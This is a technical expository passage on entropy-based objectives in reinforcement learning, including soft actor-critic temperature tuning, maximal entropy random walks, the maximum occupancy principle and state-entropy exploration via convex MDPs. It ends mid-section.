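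Tiapkin and colleagues use the same induction to prove their result on trajectory entropy. They have to assume deterministic transitions, because the entropy of a random transition would otherwise enter Q and make some actions better than others. This assumption isn't necessary for cumulative action entropy.

Since V is the same in every state, the objective gives the agent no reason to prefer one state to another, regardless of how often it has visited them.

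A random walk shows how slowly such an agent can explore. Suppose the agent can move left or right along a line of n states, and moving left in the first state has no effect. Starting from the first state, the uniform policy takes 2 steps on average to reach the second, another 4 to reach the third, then 6, 8 and so on. The average total to reach the last state is 2 + 4 + … + 2(n − 1) = n(n − 1) steps. That is 90 steps for 10 states and 9,900 for 100 states, where an agent that always moved right would need only 99.

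The expected time to reach the end of a chain also depends on how the designer defines the actions. In the five-state chain of Yu and colleagues, an action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers from 0.8 upwards move the agent right. An agent that chooses uniformly therefore moves right one time in ten. It needs 9,220 steps on average to reach the end, compared with 20 if left and right were equally likely, and Yu and colleagues limited episodes to 50 steps.

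This is compatible with the common claim that soft reinforcement learning improves exploration, which Haarnoja and colleagues, for example, report seeing in practice. Their agents have rewards to learn from, and rewards make a policy less random in the states where it has had a lot of training. As Yu and colleagues point out, the states where the policy still acts randomly are then usually the under-trained ones, so the entropy term can draw the agent towards them. Without rewards to reduce the randomness elsewhere, this attraction is absent, at least for an agent that solves the soft Bellman equations exactly.

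The uniform-policy result also requires equal numbers of actions and runs of equal length. The Left/Right example violates the condition on actions, and the five-state chain violates the condition on length because the agent can end the episode. One way to avoid the dependence on the number of actions is to penalise divergence from a reference policy, as Schulman and colleagues do, instead of rewarding entropy. Without rewards, the reference policy is then optimal in every environment because its penalty is zero. If the reference policy is uniform and every state has the same number of actions, k, the penalty differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant. In the Left/Right example k varies, but with this penalty the agent no longer gains from the four actions at B, so it goes right half the time.

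### Choosing a target instead of a temperature

When actions are continuous, as they are for most robots, the sum in the formula for V becomes an integral that one usually cannot compute. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues, approximates the solution by alternating between two steps. The critic learns Q for the current policy, including the entropy of its future actions. The actor, usually restricted to Gaussian distributions, then reduces its KL divergence from the softmax of Q.

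The 2018 version of the algorithm also adjusts the temperature during training. The designer sets a target entropy H̄, and the problem becomes one of maximising reward while keeping the expected action entropy at or above H̄ at every time step. The temperature is the Lagrange multiplier of this constraint, in other words the price of entropy in units of reward. The algorithm updates it by gradient descent on

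J(α) = α · (average action entropy − H̄).

α falls when the policy's entropy is above the target, which gives reward more weight in the actor's objective, and rises when the entropy is below it.

*Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang et al., 2025) gives the usual default for the target entropy H̄ as minus the number of action dimensions. The target can be negative because the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on its density. A uniform choice from an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is negative when w is below 1. For a single action between −1 and 1, the maximum entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. A target of −1 corresponds to a uniform choice from an interval about 0.37 wide, just under a fifth of the range.

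The constraint applies to the average entropy over states, so entropy can vary from one state to another. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted the policy to stay random where the best action is uncertain and become more deterministic where one action is clearly better.

Their derivation sets a minimum entropy for each time step, which can be stricter than one for the whole run. In the Left/Right example, suppose going left earns a reward of 1 and we require 0.75 bits at each of the two decisions. The second decision can have 2 bits of entropy if the agent went right and none if it went left, so the agent must go right with probability 0.375. Its expected reward is then 0.625. If we instead require 1.5 bits in total, it can go right with probability 0.306 and earn 0.694 on average. The temperature that produces this policy is 0.45.

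The algorithm used in practice is closer to the looser requirement, because it uses a single temperature for all time steps and averages the entropy over states from stored experience. In tests on simulated robots, Haarnoja and colleagues found that automatic tuning worked well in every environment. They also used the algorithm to train a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours.

### A budget for the whole run

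Zhan and colleagues object that the critic in soft actor-critic learns a mixture of reward and weighted entropy, so the values it should be learning change whenever the temperature changes, even if the policy and the environment stay the same. They also object that the temperature responds only to the entropy of single steps and ignores how random the agent will be later. Their further claim that the usual method imposes the same entropy target on every state overstates the constraint, since Haarnoja and colleagues constrain only the average entropy.

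Their alternative, trajectory-entropy-constrained reinforcement learning, trains two critics. One estimates the discounted sum of future rewards. The other, Q_e, estimates the discounted sum of action entropies from the next step onwards, using the target

γ · H(π(·|s′)) + γ · Q_e(s′,a′).

Neither estimate contains the temperature α. The actor adds the two, with α as the weight on entropy, and so maximises the same objective as before. The temperature update compares the current action entropy plus Q_e with a budget for the whole run. Choe and Kim had separated the two estimates in 2024 for a different family of algorithms, so the main novelty here is the budget.

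Despite the name, the budget does not limit trajectory entropy in Shannon's sense. Zhan and colleagues define "trajectory entropy" as

E[Σ γᵗ H(π(·|s_t))],

which is discounted cumulative action entropy. It leaves out the entropy of the starting state and of the environment's transitions. The usage is common. Haarnoja and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the soft objective maximises the entropy of the whole trajectory distribution, which is true in deterministic environments but not in general. Choe and Kim also use the term for a discounted sum of action entropies, but they specify deterministic dynamics.

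Zhan and colleagues set their budget to ρH̄/(1 − γ), where ρ is a scaling factor. With ρ = 1, their constraint is identical to the single-step constraint if the stored states have the same distribution as the states that the current policy visits in the long run. The expected action entropy is then the same at every future step, so the discounted sum is the single-step average divided by 1 − γ. In practice, the two constraints can differ because the store contains states from older policies, episodes end, and Q_e is a learned estimate.

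The experiments nevertheless show clear gains. Zhan and colleagues added their method to DSAC-T, a recent variant of soft actor-critic, and called the result DSAC-E. They tested it on eight simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task.

| Task | DSAC-E | DSAC-T | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,542 | 10,829 | 9,336 |
| Ant | 8,640 | 7,086 | 6,427 |
| Walker2d | 7,780 | 6,424 | 6,201 |
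| Hopper | 3,901 | 3,660 | 2,483 |
| HalfCheetah | 17,904 | 17,025 | 16,573 |

DSAC-E matched or beat every other algorithm on all eight tasks, though its lead on Hopper was smaller than the spread between runs, and it tied with DSAC-T and soft actor-critic on the inverted double pendulum. The later version of *Mind Your Entropy*, for ICML 2026, extends the comparison to ten tasks, including robotic manipulation and driving from camera images. It again reports higher returns and more stable training than the baselines.

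Zhan and colleagues also argue theoretically that a well-chosen budget raises the upper bound on the agent's return. But a higher bound does not guarantee a higher return, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

An ablation on the Humanoid task removed the components one at a time. Lowering DSAC-T's entropy target alone, by setting ρ to 20, raised its score from 10,829 to 11,455. Separating the critics then raised it to 11,786, and adding the budget for the whole run raised it to 12,542. More than a third of the total improvement therefore came from the lower target, which needs neither of the new components.

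That target is extremely low. The humanoid has 17 action dimensions and the discount factor is 0.99, so with ρ = 20 the budget is −34,000, or −20 per action dimension at each step. A uniform distribution over an interval about two billionths wide has an entropy of −20, so a policy that met the budget would be practically deterministic. Zhan and colleagues chose ρ = 20 for Humanoid and Walker2d because these robots easily fall over when their actions are too random. On Ant, where they kept ρ at 1, the improvement over DSAC-T was still 22%.

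## Entropy of whole trajectories

Trajectory entropy is simplest when each action has only one possible outcome, so that the agent's choices determine its whole path. For a fixed start and number of steps, the agent maximises trajectory entropy by making all possible paths equally likely. Physicists study this problem as a particle hopping between the nodes of a graph, where an action is the choice of a neighbouring node.

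### Random steps and random paths

*Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) compares two walks. The generic random walk moves to each neighbour of its current node with equal probability, which maximises the entropy of each step. The maximal entropy random walk maximises the entropy of the whole path, which requires taking account of where each step leads.

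To construct it, let A be the matrix with A_ij = 1 if nodes i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of A and ψ the matching eigenvector, which has only positive entries. The walk steps from i to j with probability

P(i → j) = A_ij ψ_j / (λ ψ_i).

These probabilities add up to 1 because Σ A_ij ψ_j = λψ_i. Along a path of t steps, the ψ of each intermediate node appears once above the line and once below it and cancels, which leaves

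P(path) = λ^(−t) · ψ_end / ψ_start.

Paths with the same length and endpoints are therefore equally likely. Under the generic walk, a path's probability is one over the product of the number of neighbours at each node along the way, so paths through well-connected nodes are less likely.

The number of long paths that start at a node is roughly proportional to its ψ, so the walk favours neighbours with more continuations. The soft Bellman equations give the same policy if there are no rewards and the run is very long, because V is then the logarithm of the number of paths still available.

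The walk's entropy grows by log λ per step. No walk can exceed this rate in the long run, because the number of t-step paths grows like λ^t and a distribution over N outcomes has entropy at most log N. Dovgal and Offret (2025), in *Maximal entropy random walks and central Markov chains*, state that exactly one walk reaches this rate on a finite connected graph, while an infinite graph may have several such walks or none. Burda, Duda and colleagues (2010), in *The various facets of random walk entropy*, trace the construction, which is older than its name, back to Shannon.

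If every node has the same number of neighbours, the two walks are identical. This agrees with the earlier result that uniform random actions are optimal when every state offers the same number of actions.

### Four nodes in a line

The smallest line on which the two walks differ has four nodes, 1–2–3–4. Each end node has only one neighbour, so there is a choice only at nodes 2 and 3, where the walk can step inward to the other inner node or outward to the end.

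Here λ is 1.618, the golden ratio, and ψ is proportional to (1, 1.618, 1.618, 1). From either middle node, the maximal entropy walk steps inward with probability 1.618/(1.618 × 1.618) = 0.618 and outward with probability 0.382. A walk can leave node 2 and return in two steps by the path 2–1–2 or the path 2–3–2. The generic walk takes the first with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/4, while the maximal entropy walk takes each with probability 0.382.

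We can also find 0.618 by counting paths. From an inner node there are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 paths of one to five steps, and from an end node there are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. With five steps left, 8 of the 13 paths from node 2 begin with an inward step, so an agent that makes all 13 paths equally likely goes inward with probability 8/13, or 0.615. The probability is 1/2 with one step left, 2/3 with two and 3/5 with three. These ratios of Fibonacci numbers approach 0.618 as the number of steps left grows.

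The maximal entropy walk adds log 1.618 = 0.481 nats of trajectory entropy per step (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). The generic walk adds 0.462 nats per step on average, because in two thirds of its steps it chooses between two equally likely moves, which adds log 2. The maximal entropy walk has lower state entropy, however, because it spends 14% of its time at each end, compared with 17% for the generic walk.

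The trade-off depends on q, the probability of stepping inward from an inner node. The walk can reach node 1 only by an outward step from node 2, so in the long run it spends 1 − q times as much time at node 1 as at node 2. The entropy rate is therefore h(q)/(2 − q), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

| Probability of stepping inward | Entropy rate (nats per step) | State entropy (nats) |
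|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (maximal entropy walk) | 0.481 | 1.283 |
| 0.5 (generic walk) | 0.462 | 1.330 |
| 0.25 | 0.321 | 1.376 |
| 0.1 | 0.171 | 1.385 |
| 0.01 | 0.028 | 1.386 |

State entropy is highest, at log 4 ≈ 1.386, when the walk spends equal time at all four nodes. That would require q = 0, but then the walk never crosses the middle and alternates between two nodes. State entropy can get arbitrarily close to log 4, but only if the walk becomes almost deterministic.

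The generic walk's distribution over the nodes doesn't require randomness. A walker that goes from one end to the other and back, remembering its direction, also spends 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 of its time at the four nodes, but its entropy rate is zero.

### Settling in the most open region

The two walks can differ greatly on larger graphs. Burda and colleagues took a 40 by 40 grid of nodes, connected opposite edges so that every node had four neighbours, and removed a small fraction of the links at random. In the long run, the generic walk spends three quarters as much time at a node that has lost a link as at an intact one. The maximal entropy walk avoids whole neighbourhoods where links are missing, and once enough links are gone, it spends nearly all its time in the largest roughly circular region that has lost none.

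This happens because a missing link reduces the number of possible continuations every time a path comes near it, and these losses multiply over a long path. Staying inside a clear region also rules out the paths that cross its border, but this loss shrinks as the region grows. The walk therefore concentrates in the largest clear region, even if that region covers a small part of the grid. That region's radius grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the grid's width, so the share of nodes it covers approaches zero as the grid grows.

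In their 2010 review, Burda and colleagues tested this on a damaged grid with four intact regions. The walk settled in the largest region when all four were discs of different sizes, and in the disc when the regions had different shapes but equal area. On a ladder 512 positions long with about a tenth of its rungs missing, the walk settled on a stretch of about 50 positions with every rung in place.

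Settling there adds little entropy. With exactly a tenth of the rungs missing, the generic walk on such a ladder has an entropy rate of 1.071 nats, and no walk can exceed log 3 = 1.099 nats because no node has more than three neighbours. The entropy-maximizing walk therefore leaves about nine tenths of the ladder largely unvisited for an improvement in path entropy of at most 2.6%.

A maximal entropy walker can appear to explore before it settles. Burda and colleagues describe a walker that starts at a random place, finds a fairly large clear region, stays for a while, and then moves to a larger one. On some graphs, the maximal entropy walk also spreads faster than the generic walk. Burda and colleagues calculated a diffusion constant about 9% higher on a repeating lattice where half the nodes have eight neighbours and the rest have four. How well path entropy works for exploration therefore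 depends on the map. On an uneven map, an agent that maximises it ends up where it has the most choices, even if it has already been there many times.

### When the environment adds entropy of its own

If actions can have random outcomes, trajectory entropy also includes the entropy of those outcomes. Tiapkin and colleagues give the Bellman equations for maximising it over a run of fixed length:

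Q(s,a) = H(P(·|s,a)) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

These are the soft Bellman equations with a temperature of 1 and no discount, except that the entropy of the next state replaces the reward. An agent that maximises trajectory entropy is therefore a soft reinforcement learning agent that is rewarded for randomness in the environment's transitions.

A robot might have the same five actions in every state. Four are deterministic moves, and the fifth replaces the picture on a screen with one of eight chosen uniformly at random. The picture affects nothing else. V is equal in all states with the same number of steps left, so the actions differ only in transition entropy, which is log 8 for the screen and 0 for a move. The softmax gives the screen a weight of 8 and each move a weight of 1, so the robot changes the picture in 8/12, or two thirds, of its steps. If it maximised cumulative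 action entropy instead, it would change the picture in one fifth of its steps.

With a thousand pictures, the robot would use the screen 99.6% of the time and hardly move. This is a version of the noisy-TV problem. The robot cannot control which picture appears and learns nothing from it, but every new picture makes its history less probable, and this objective rewards improbable histories.

An agent that starts without knowing the transition probabilities has to estimate them before it can compute this reward. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that one of their algorithms comes within ε of the maximum trajectory entropy after a number of trial runs proportional to 1/ε. Without an entropy term, the number of runs needed to learn a nearly optimal policy for an ordinary reward is generally proportional to 1/ε². The algorithm needs fewer runs because the log-sum-exp formula for V is smooth, so the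 loss from acting on a slightly wrong Q is proportional to the square of the error.

The practical value of this guarantee is doubtful because its other factors are so large. The bound grows as H⁸S⁴A/ε, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The bound for the paper's simpler algorithm grows as H³SA/ε² when ε is small. For the 31-state chain in the paper's experiments, with runs of 20 steps, the 1/ε bound is smaller only when ε is below about 10⁻¹¹, ignoring constants and logarithms.

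### What the predictor has to predict

Ziebart arrived at causal entropy from a different problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the maximum entropy approach picks the most random policy that matches the observed statistics, to avoid assuming anything the data don't support. If the entropy is measured over whole paths, random outcomes cause two separate problems.

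Suppose that Left always leads to X, while Right leads to Y nine times in ten and to Z otherwise. The most random distribution over the three paths gives each a probability of 1/3, so the agent goes right with probability 2/3. But this also makes Y and Z equally likely after Right, which contradicts the environment's transition probabilities. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that the distribution with the most entropy over paths may not be one that any policy could produce.

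We can avoid this by fixing the transition probabilities and letting only the policy vary. The environment then adds 0.325 nats of entropy whenever the agent goes right, so the odds of Right are exp(0.325) ≈ 1.38 to 1, a probability of 0.58. The agent can carry out this policy, but the policy favours Right only because the outcome is uncertain. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the extra term "bonus entropy". In inverse reinforcement learning, including this term amounts to assuming that people like noise, and the demonstrations may give no evidence of that.

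In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey maximise causal entropy instead. Causal entropy measures only the randomness of the choice between Left and Right, so maximising it gives Right a probability of 1/2. For tasks that never end, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) defines causal entropy as the long-run average of −log π(a|s). On the four-node line, where each action has a certain outcome, that average is the walk's entropy rate.

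Gleave and Toyer mention that maximum entropy can be justified in terms of prediction, because among the distributions consistent with the data, the one with the highest entropy minimises the worst-case expected logarithmic loss. The two entropies are also expected logarithmic losses, but for different prediction tasks. For a predictor with access to the policy and the environment, the cumulative action entropy is the expected total loss from forecasting only the actions, each after observing the current state. If the predictor has to forecast the states as well, the expected total loss is the trajectory entropy.

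Someone trying to intercept a courier has to forecast the states as well. They don't care whether the courier turned left because of a coin toss or a blocked road. Savas and colleagues maximise the entropy of paths to make an agent's route hard to predict while it still completes its task. The transition term belongs in this objective, because a courier who removed it would ignore routes that traffic makes harder to predict.

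But the noise has to affect something the observer wants to know. The robot with the screen has high trajectory entropy, yet it stands still two thirds of the time, so anyone looking for it can start where it was last seen. To hide the robot, the path should record only what the observer needs to predict, here the robot's position. An agent that must be easy to predict would instead minimise trajectory entropy.

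### Occupying path space as a goal

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues make their weighted sum of action and transition entropy, with weights α and β, the agent's only goal. They call this the maximum occupancy principle: an agent should occupy as much of the space of future actions and states as it can. The value of a state is

V(s) = α log Σ exp([β H(P(·|s,a)) + γ E[V(s′)]]/α),

and the policy is the softmax of the terms in the sum. It depends on the weights only through the ratio β/α.

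Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the use of entropy from a few conditions. Occupying a less probable path should count for more, the measure should vary smoothly, and the expected occupancy of a two-step path should be the sum of the occupancies of its steps. They prove that only −k log p, with k positive, satisfies these conditions. Here p is the joint probability of an action and the state it leads to, so the formula weights action entropy and state entropy equally. Using unequal weights is a further choice, and in most of their simulations β, the weight on state entropy, is zero. These agents therefore maximise discounted cumulative action entropy, which is soft reinforcement learning without rewards.

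We saw earlier that such an agent acts uniformly at random if every state offers equally many actions and every run lasts equally long. The simulations break these conditions, mainly because the agent can die. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so its value is zero. Suppose one action is fatal and every other action leads to states where the agent will always have nine safe options. The value of those states is α log 9/(1 − γ), so the odds of the fatal action against any one safe action are 9^(−γ/(1−γ)) to 1. These odds are 1 to 9 when γ = 0.5 and about 1 to 387 million when γ = 0.9. A far-sighted agent will therefore behave almost deterministically when its survival is at stake and randomly when it is safe.

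Four of the simulations with β = 0 compare this agent with one that maximises a reward. In the four-room environment, the reward is for food; in the others, it is for staying alive. The reward-maximising agents also take some actions at random, at a rate that gives them the same average lifetime as this agent.

| Simulation | Maximum occupancy agent | Reward-maximising agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms with food in the corners | enters all four rooms and goes straight to food when its energy is low | stays around one food source most of the time |
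| Mouse luring a cat away from food | circles the obstacle about equally often in both directions | circles clockwise up to 90% of the time |
| Cart balancing a pole | swings the pole through a wide range of angles | keeps the pole almost upright |
| Four-legged robot | walks far, sometimes jumping and spinning | makes much shorter excursions |

The contrast partly follows from the choice of reward, because an agent rewarded only for staying alive gains nothing by moving once it is safe. Still, the simulations show that an agent that maximises only action entropy can behave purposefully, for example by looking for food, as long as death removes all further choices.

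This would not work with the penalty discussed earlier for diverging from a uniform policy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the penalty turns the agent into a random walker that no longer avoids death.

A positive β brings back the attraction to noise. In a version of the four rooms, one room moved the agent to a random neighbouring spot whatever it did. The agent spent more time there as β increased. It spent less time there when the discount factor was closer to 1, because it could not reliably reach food without controlling its movements. In a similar test with the cart and pole, pushes sometimes failed on one half of the track. An agent with β = 0 avoided that half, and agents with higher β spent more time in it.

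In another simulation, the agent can open or close a fence that confines a pet. The fence is open about half the time with β = 0 and almost always with β = 1. The pet moves at random, so to the agent it is part of the environment's noise, and the agent opens the fence because of the same term that attracted it to the noisy room. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this behavior as a basic form of altruism, but the agent would do the same for a machine that generated random numbers.

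The reasons for treating occupancy as a goal come from the study of behaviour. It is often hard to define a reward without making an arbitrary choice. A vacuum-cleaning robot, for example, could maximise the weight of the dust it collects, the volume of that dust, or energy efficiency. Animals also keep varying their behaviour after long training. Mice still make occasional random choices in simple tasks they know well, and adult birds vary songs they have already learned. Maximising a fixed reward in a familiar environment doesn't require such variety, whereas an occupancy agent never stops varying its behaviour. On this view, food and survival matter because they let an animal keep moving. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* calls this an inversion of the traditional picture, in which curiosity evolved to serve reward.

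The observations on animals are a good argument against pure reward maximisation, but they do not support occupancy in particular, since an agent with ordinary rewards and an entropy bonus would also stay variable. A designer who gives up rewards still has to choose what the agent should value, by deciding which states count as death, which variables belong to the state, how far ahead the agent looks and how large β is.

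*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot see everything. Its agent lives on a five-by-five grid with two food sources and can tell whether a source has food only by going there. The agent's state includes its beliefs about whether each source has food. The agent often switched between the sources, whereas agents based on active inference and empowerment, two other theories of motivation, mostly stayed near one.

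These simulations again use β = 0. With a positive β, the transition entropy would include uncertainty about how the agent's beliefs will change. Observations away from the food are pure noise in this model and have no effect on how the beliefs change, so they would add no reward, but visiting a source that might be empty would add some. This would remove one kind of noisy television, though a source that kept filling and emptying at random would still attract the agent.

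When the state does not include beliefs, the objective does not distinguish information from noise. Viteri and colleagues analysed the maximum occupancy principle with equal weights in a five-state environment, where one initial action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Among policies that depend only on the current state, every optimal one takes that action with probability 1/3, so the agent never learns this fact two-thirds of the time.

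## Entropy of visited states and state marginal matching

State entropy rewards an agent for leaving a region where it has already spent most of its time, unlike the objective of the maximal entropy walk on the damaged grid. Moving a little probability to state s changes the entropy by an amount that increases with −log ρ(s), so the agent gains most by going more often to its least visited states.

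### A target for the visits

Hazan and colleagues score a policy by a smooth concave function of its state marginal ρ, with entropy as the main example. In the state marginal matching of Lee and colleagues, the designer supplies a target distribution p\* and the agent minimises

D(ρ‖p\*) = −H(ρ) − Σ ρ(s) log p\*(s).

A uniform target makes the last term the same for every policy, so the agent simply maximises state entropy.

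Any other target adds a reward. If we write the target as p\*(s) ∝ exp(r(s)/α), minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising

Σ ρ(s) r(s) + α H(ρ),

which is expected reward plus state entropy at temperature α. Doubling a state's target probability relative to the others raises its reward by α log 2.

In the Left/Right example, suppose the target for the end states is 60% X, 30% Y and 10% Z. The agent can match it exactly by going right with probability 0.4 and then choosing Z with probability 0.25. If we drop the entropy term and reward only log p\*, the agent always goes to X, the most probable state under the target. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) describes this failure in an agent that was supposed to spread out along a boundary defined by its own uncertainty. When it was rewarded only for being near the boundary, the agent went to one part of it and stayed there.

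Besides marking dangerous states, a target can express preferences for some states over others, and Lee and colleagues mention learning it from data on human preferences. But a low target probability discourages visits to a state without preventing them. In the earlier variant, Right leads to Y nine times in ten and otherwise to Z. Suppose Z is dangerous and the target gives 49% each to X and Y and 2% to Z. The agent matches this target most closely by going right half the time, which takes it to Z in 5% of runs. To stay within 2%, it could go right in at most a fifth of runs. If the target for Z were zero, the divergence would be infinite unless the agent never went right.

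A firm limit therefore has to be a separate constraint. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) notes that earlier theoretical work on entropy maximisation cannot guarantee that the agent respects such limits, and proves convergence for a method that includes them.

The direction of the divergence also matters. With a uniform target in the last example, minimising D(ρ‖p\*) gives Right a probability of 0.58, as maximising trajectory entropy did, while minimising D(p\*‖ρ) gives it 2/3. The second divergence weights all three states equally, however rarely the agent reaches them, so reaching Z matters more. Hazan and colleagues suggest that it may encourage uniform coverage more strongly, and they used it in their experiments.

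### Why no fixed reward is enough

The expected reward per step is Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), which is linear in the state-action marginal. The achievable marginals form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, because they must satisfy linear equations that balance arrivals at each state against departures. A linear function on a polytope has a maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. State entropy is strictly concave in the state marginal, so its maximum can lie away from the corners, where only a random policy or a mixture of policies can reach it.

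In the original Left/Right example, the final-state entropy is highest when the agent reaches X, Y and Z equally often. If one of them has a higher reward than the others, the agent always goes there, and the entropy is zero. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including the even split. More generally, if ρ\* is the marginal with maximum entropy, the fixed reward −log ρ\*(s) makes the policy that produces ρ\* optimal, but some deterministic policy is equally good.

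*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) includes a lemma stating that, for some environments and objectives, no fixed reward on states and actions has exactly the same optimal policies as the objective. Including the agent's history in the state would not remove this limitation, because expected reward would still be linear in the probabilities of whole runs.

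Randomness is not always necessary. The agent that walked down the corridor of eight cells had the maximum state entropy with a deterministic policy.

Like state entropy, cumulative action entropy isn't linear in the marginal and leads to random policies, but the soft Bellman equations can maximise it. Its pseudo-reward, −log π(a|s), depends only on the policy in state s, so the agent can solve for one state at a time, working backwards. The pseudo-reward for state entropy, −log ρ(s), depends on what the agent does in every state from which it might reach s.

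Treating this pseudo-reward as an ordinary reward can make the agent oscillate. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms at the start of each run and goes to the first 60% of the time. The pseudo-reward is 0.74 bits for the first room and 1.32 bits for the second, so training on these values makes the agent always choose the second. The pseudo-reward then becomes zero for the second room and infinite for the first, so further training makes the agent switch back to the first.

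### A game between a policy and a reward

Zahavy and colleagues call the problem of minimising a convex function of the state-action marginal, or equivalently maximising a concave one, a convex MDP. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where the function is linear. Other special cases include imitating an expert by matching the expert's marginal, and pure exploration, where the function is negative entropy.

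For entropy, the route back to ordinary methods takes one line. For any distribution q over states,

Σ ρ(s) [−log q(s)] = H(ρ) + D(ρ‖q).

The divergence is zero when q = ρ and positive otherwise, so H(ρ) is the minimum of the left-hand side over q. Maximising state entropy is therefore a game in which one player chooses the policy to make the left-hand side large and the other chooses q to make it small. For a fixed q, the first player solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −log q(s). Lee and colleagues derive this game for an arbitrary target distribution p\* by adding log p\*(s) to the reward.

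Zahavy and colleagues extend the construction to any suitable convex function f through its Fenchel conjugate, f\*(λ) = max over y of [λ·y − f(y)]. It gives

f(ρ) = max over λ of [λ·ρ − f\*(λ)],

where the opponent chooses a cost λ for each state-action pair. Since f\*(λ) does not depend on the policy, the agent again only has to maximise a known reward, −λ. The same approach can handle convex constraints on the marginal.

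The players take turns for K rounds. A player's regret is how much worse it did than if it had made the best single choice, judged in hindsight, in every round. The error of the average marginal is at most the sum of the players' average regrets. Standard algorithms have average regrets proportional to 1/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

Reward is "enough" here in a limited sense. Any reward-maximising algorithm can serve as the policy player, but the rewards have to change from round to round, and the solution is the average of the resulting policies. Even if we knew the opponent's final reward, maximising it would not generally recover the solution, because of the ties described above. The game computes the optimum for f, but the designer still has to choose f.

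### Building up a mixture of policies

The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues is a form of the Frank-Wolfe method, which maximises a concave function by solving a series of linear problems. It relies on two subroutines: a planner that finds a nearly optimal policy for any given reward, and an estimator of the state marginal. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the state marginal ρ of the current mixture of policies.
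2. Set the reward of each state to the slope of the objective there, which for entropy is −log ρ(s) minus a constant.
3. Use the planner to find a policy that maximises this reward.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with weight η and multiply the older weights by 1 − η.

An agent using a mixture of policies draws one policy at the start of a run and keeps it throughout. The mixture's state marginal is then the weighted average of the policies' state marginals, as the concavity argument requires. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state would not produce this weighted average, as the earlier six-state example showed.

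For final-state entropy in the Left/Right example, suppose the mixture starts with the policy that always goes to X, and η is 0.1. Y and Z tie in the first round, and we break the tie in favour of Y.

| Round | X | Y | Z | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.891 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.247 | 0.163 | 1.373 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.309 | 0.343 | 1.583 |

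The maximum is 1.585 bits. Every policy in the mixture is deterministic, and all the randomness comes from drawing one of them at the start. As before, we can convert the mixture's visit frequencies into a single stochastic policy with the same marginal.

Adding a small constant σ to ρ(s) inside the logarithm prevents states that the agent has never visited from having an infinite reward. For smooth objectives, the bound on the number of planner calls does not depend on the number of states. But the slope of the smoothed entropy can change very quickly when ρ(s) is near zero, which makes the bound depend on the number of states again. The bound for coming within 0.1 nats of the maximum in an environment with 100 states is about 25 million calls. If the agent also has to learn how the environment works, the bound on the number of runs includes a term proportional to S³/ε⁶, where S is the number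 of states and ε the permitted error.

Later analyses improve the dependence on ε. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) studies large environments whose transition probabilities have a known linear structure. Its algorithm needs a number of runs proportional to 1/ε⁴ when it collects new runs for each policy. Reusing stored runs reduces this to 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. In both cases the dependence on ε is the same as for ordinary rewards in this setting, although the theorems smooth the entropy by a fixed amount.

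These guarantees do not automatically extend to neural networks. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a network's parameters determine the marginal in a highly non-convex way, so optimizing the parameters is a non-convex problem even if the objective is concave in the marginal. Hazan and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the planner works.

Lee and colleagues use fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. In each round, they fit a density model q to the states visited in all earlier rounds, train a policy on the reward log p\*(s) − log q(s), and add the states this policy visits to the data. They keep the policies from every round, and the agent picks one with equal probability at the start of each run.

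For entropy, this is almost the same algorithm. Zahavy and colleagues show that the game reduces to Frank-Wolfe when the policy player gives its best response and the opponent chooses the best cost for the average marginal so far. The main difference is that fictitious play weights all rounds equally. In the example above, it would reach X, Y and Z once each in the first three rounds, which gives exactly the maximum entropy. The entropy would drop in the fourth round and then deviate less and less from the maximum.

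The averaging is essential because each policy maximises the reward of its own round, so it can be deterministic and cover very few states on its own. Lee and colleagues argue that curiosity methods, which reward an agent for reaching states that a model predicts badly, approximately play the same game but keep only the latest policy.

They also describe a version with several policies, indexed by z, that divide the states among themselves. By Bayes' rule,

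−log ρ(s) = −log ρ_z(s) + log p(z|s) − log p(z).

Policy z is therefore rewarded for visiting states that it has rarely visited and from which an observer could identify it. Earlier methods for discovering diverse skills used the last two terms but left out the first, which drives each policy to spread its own visits.

### Measuring entropy by distance

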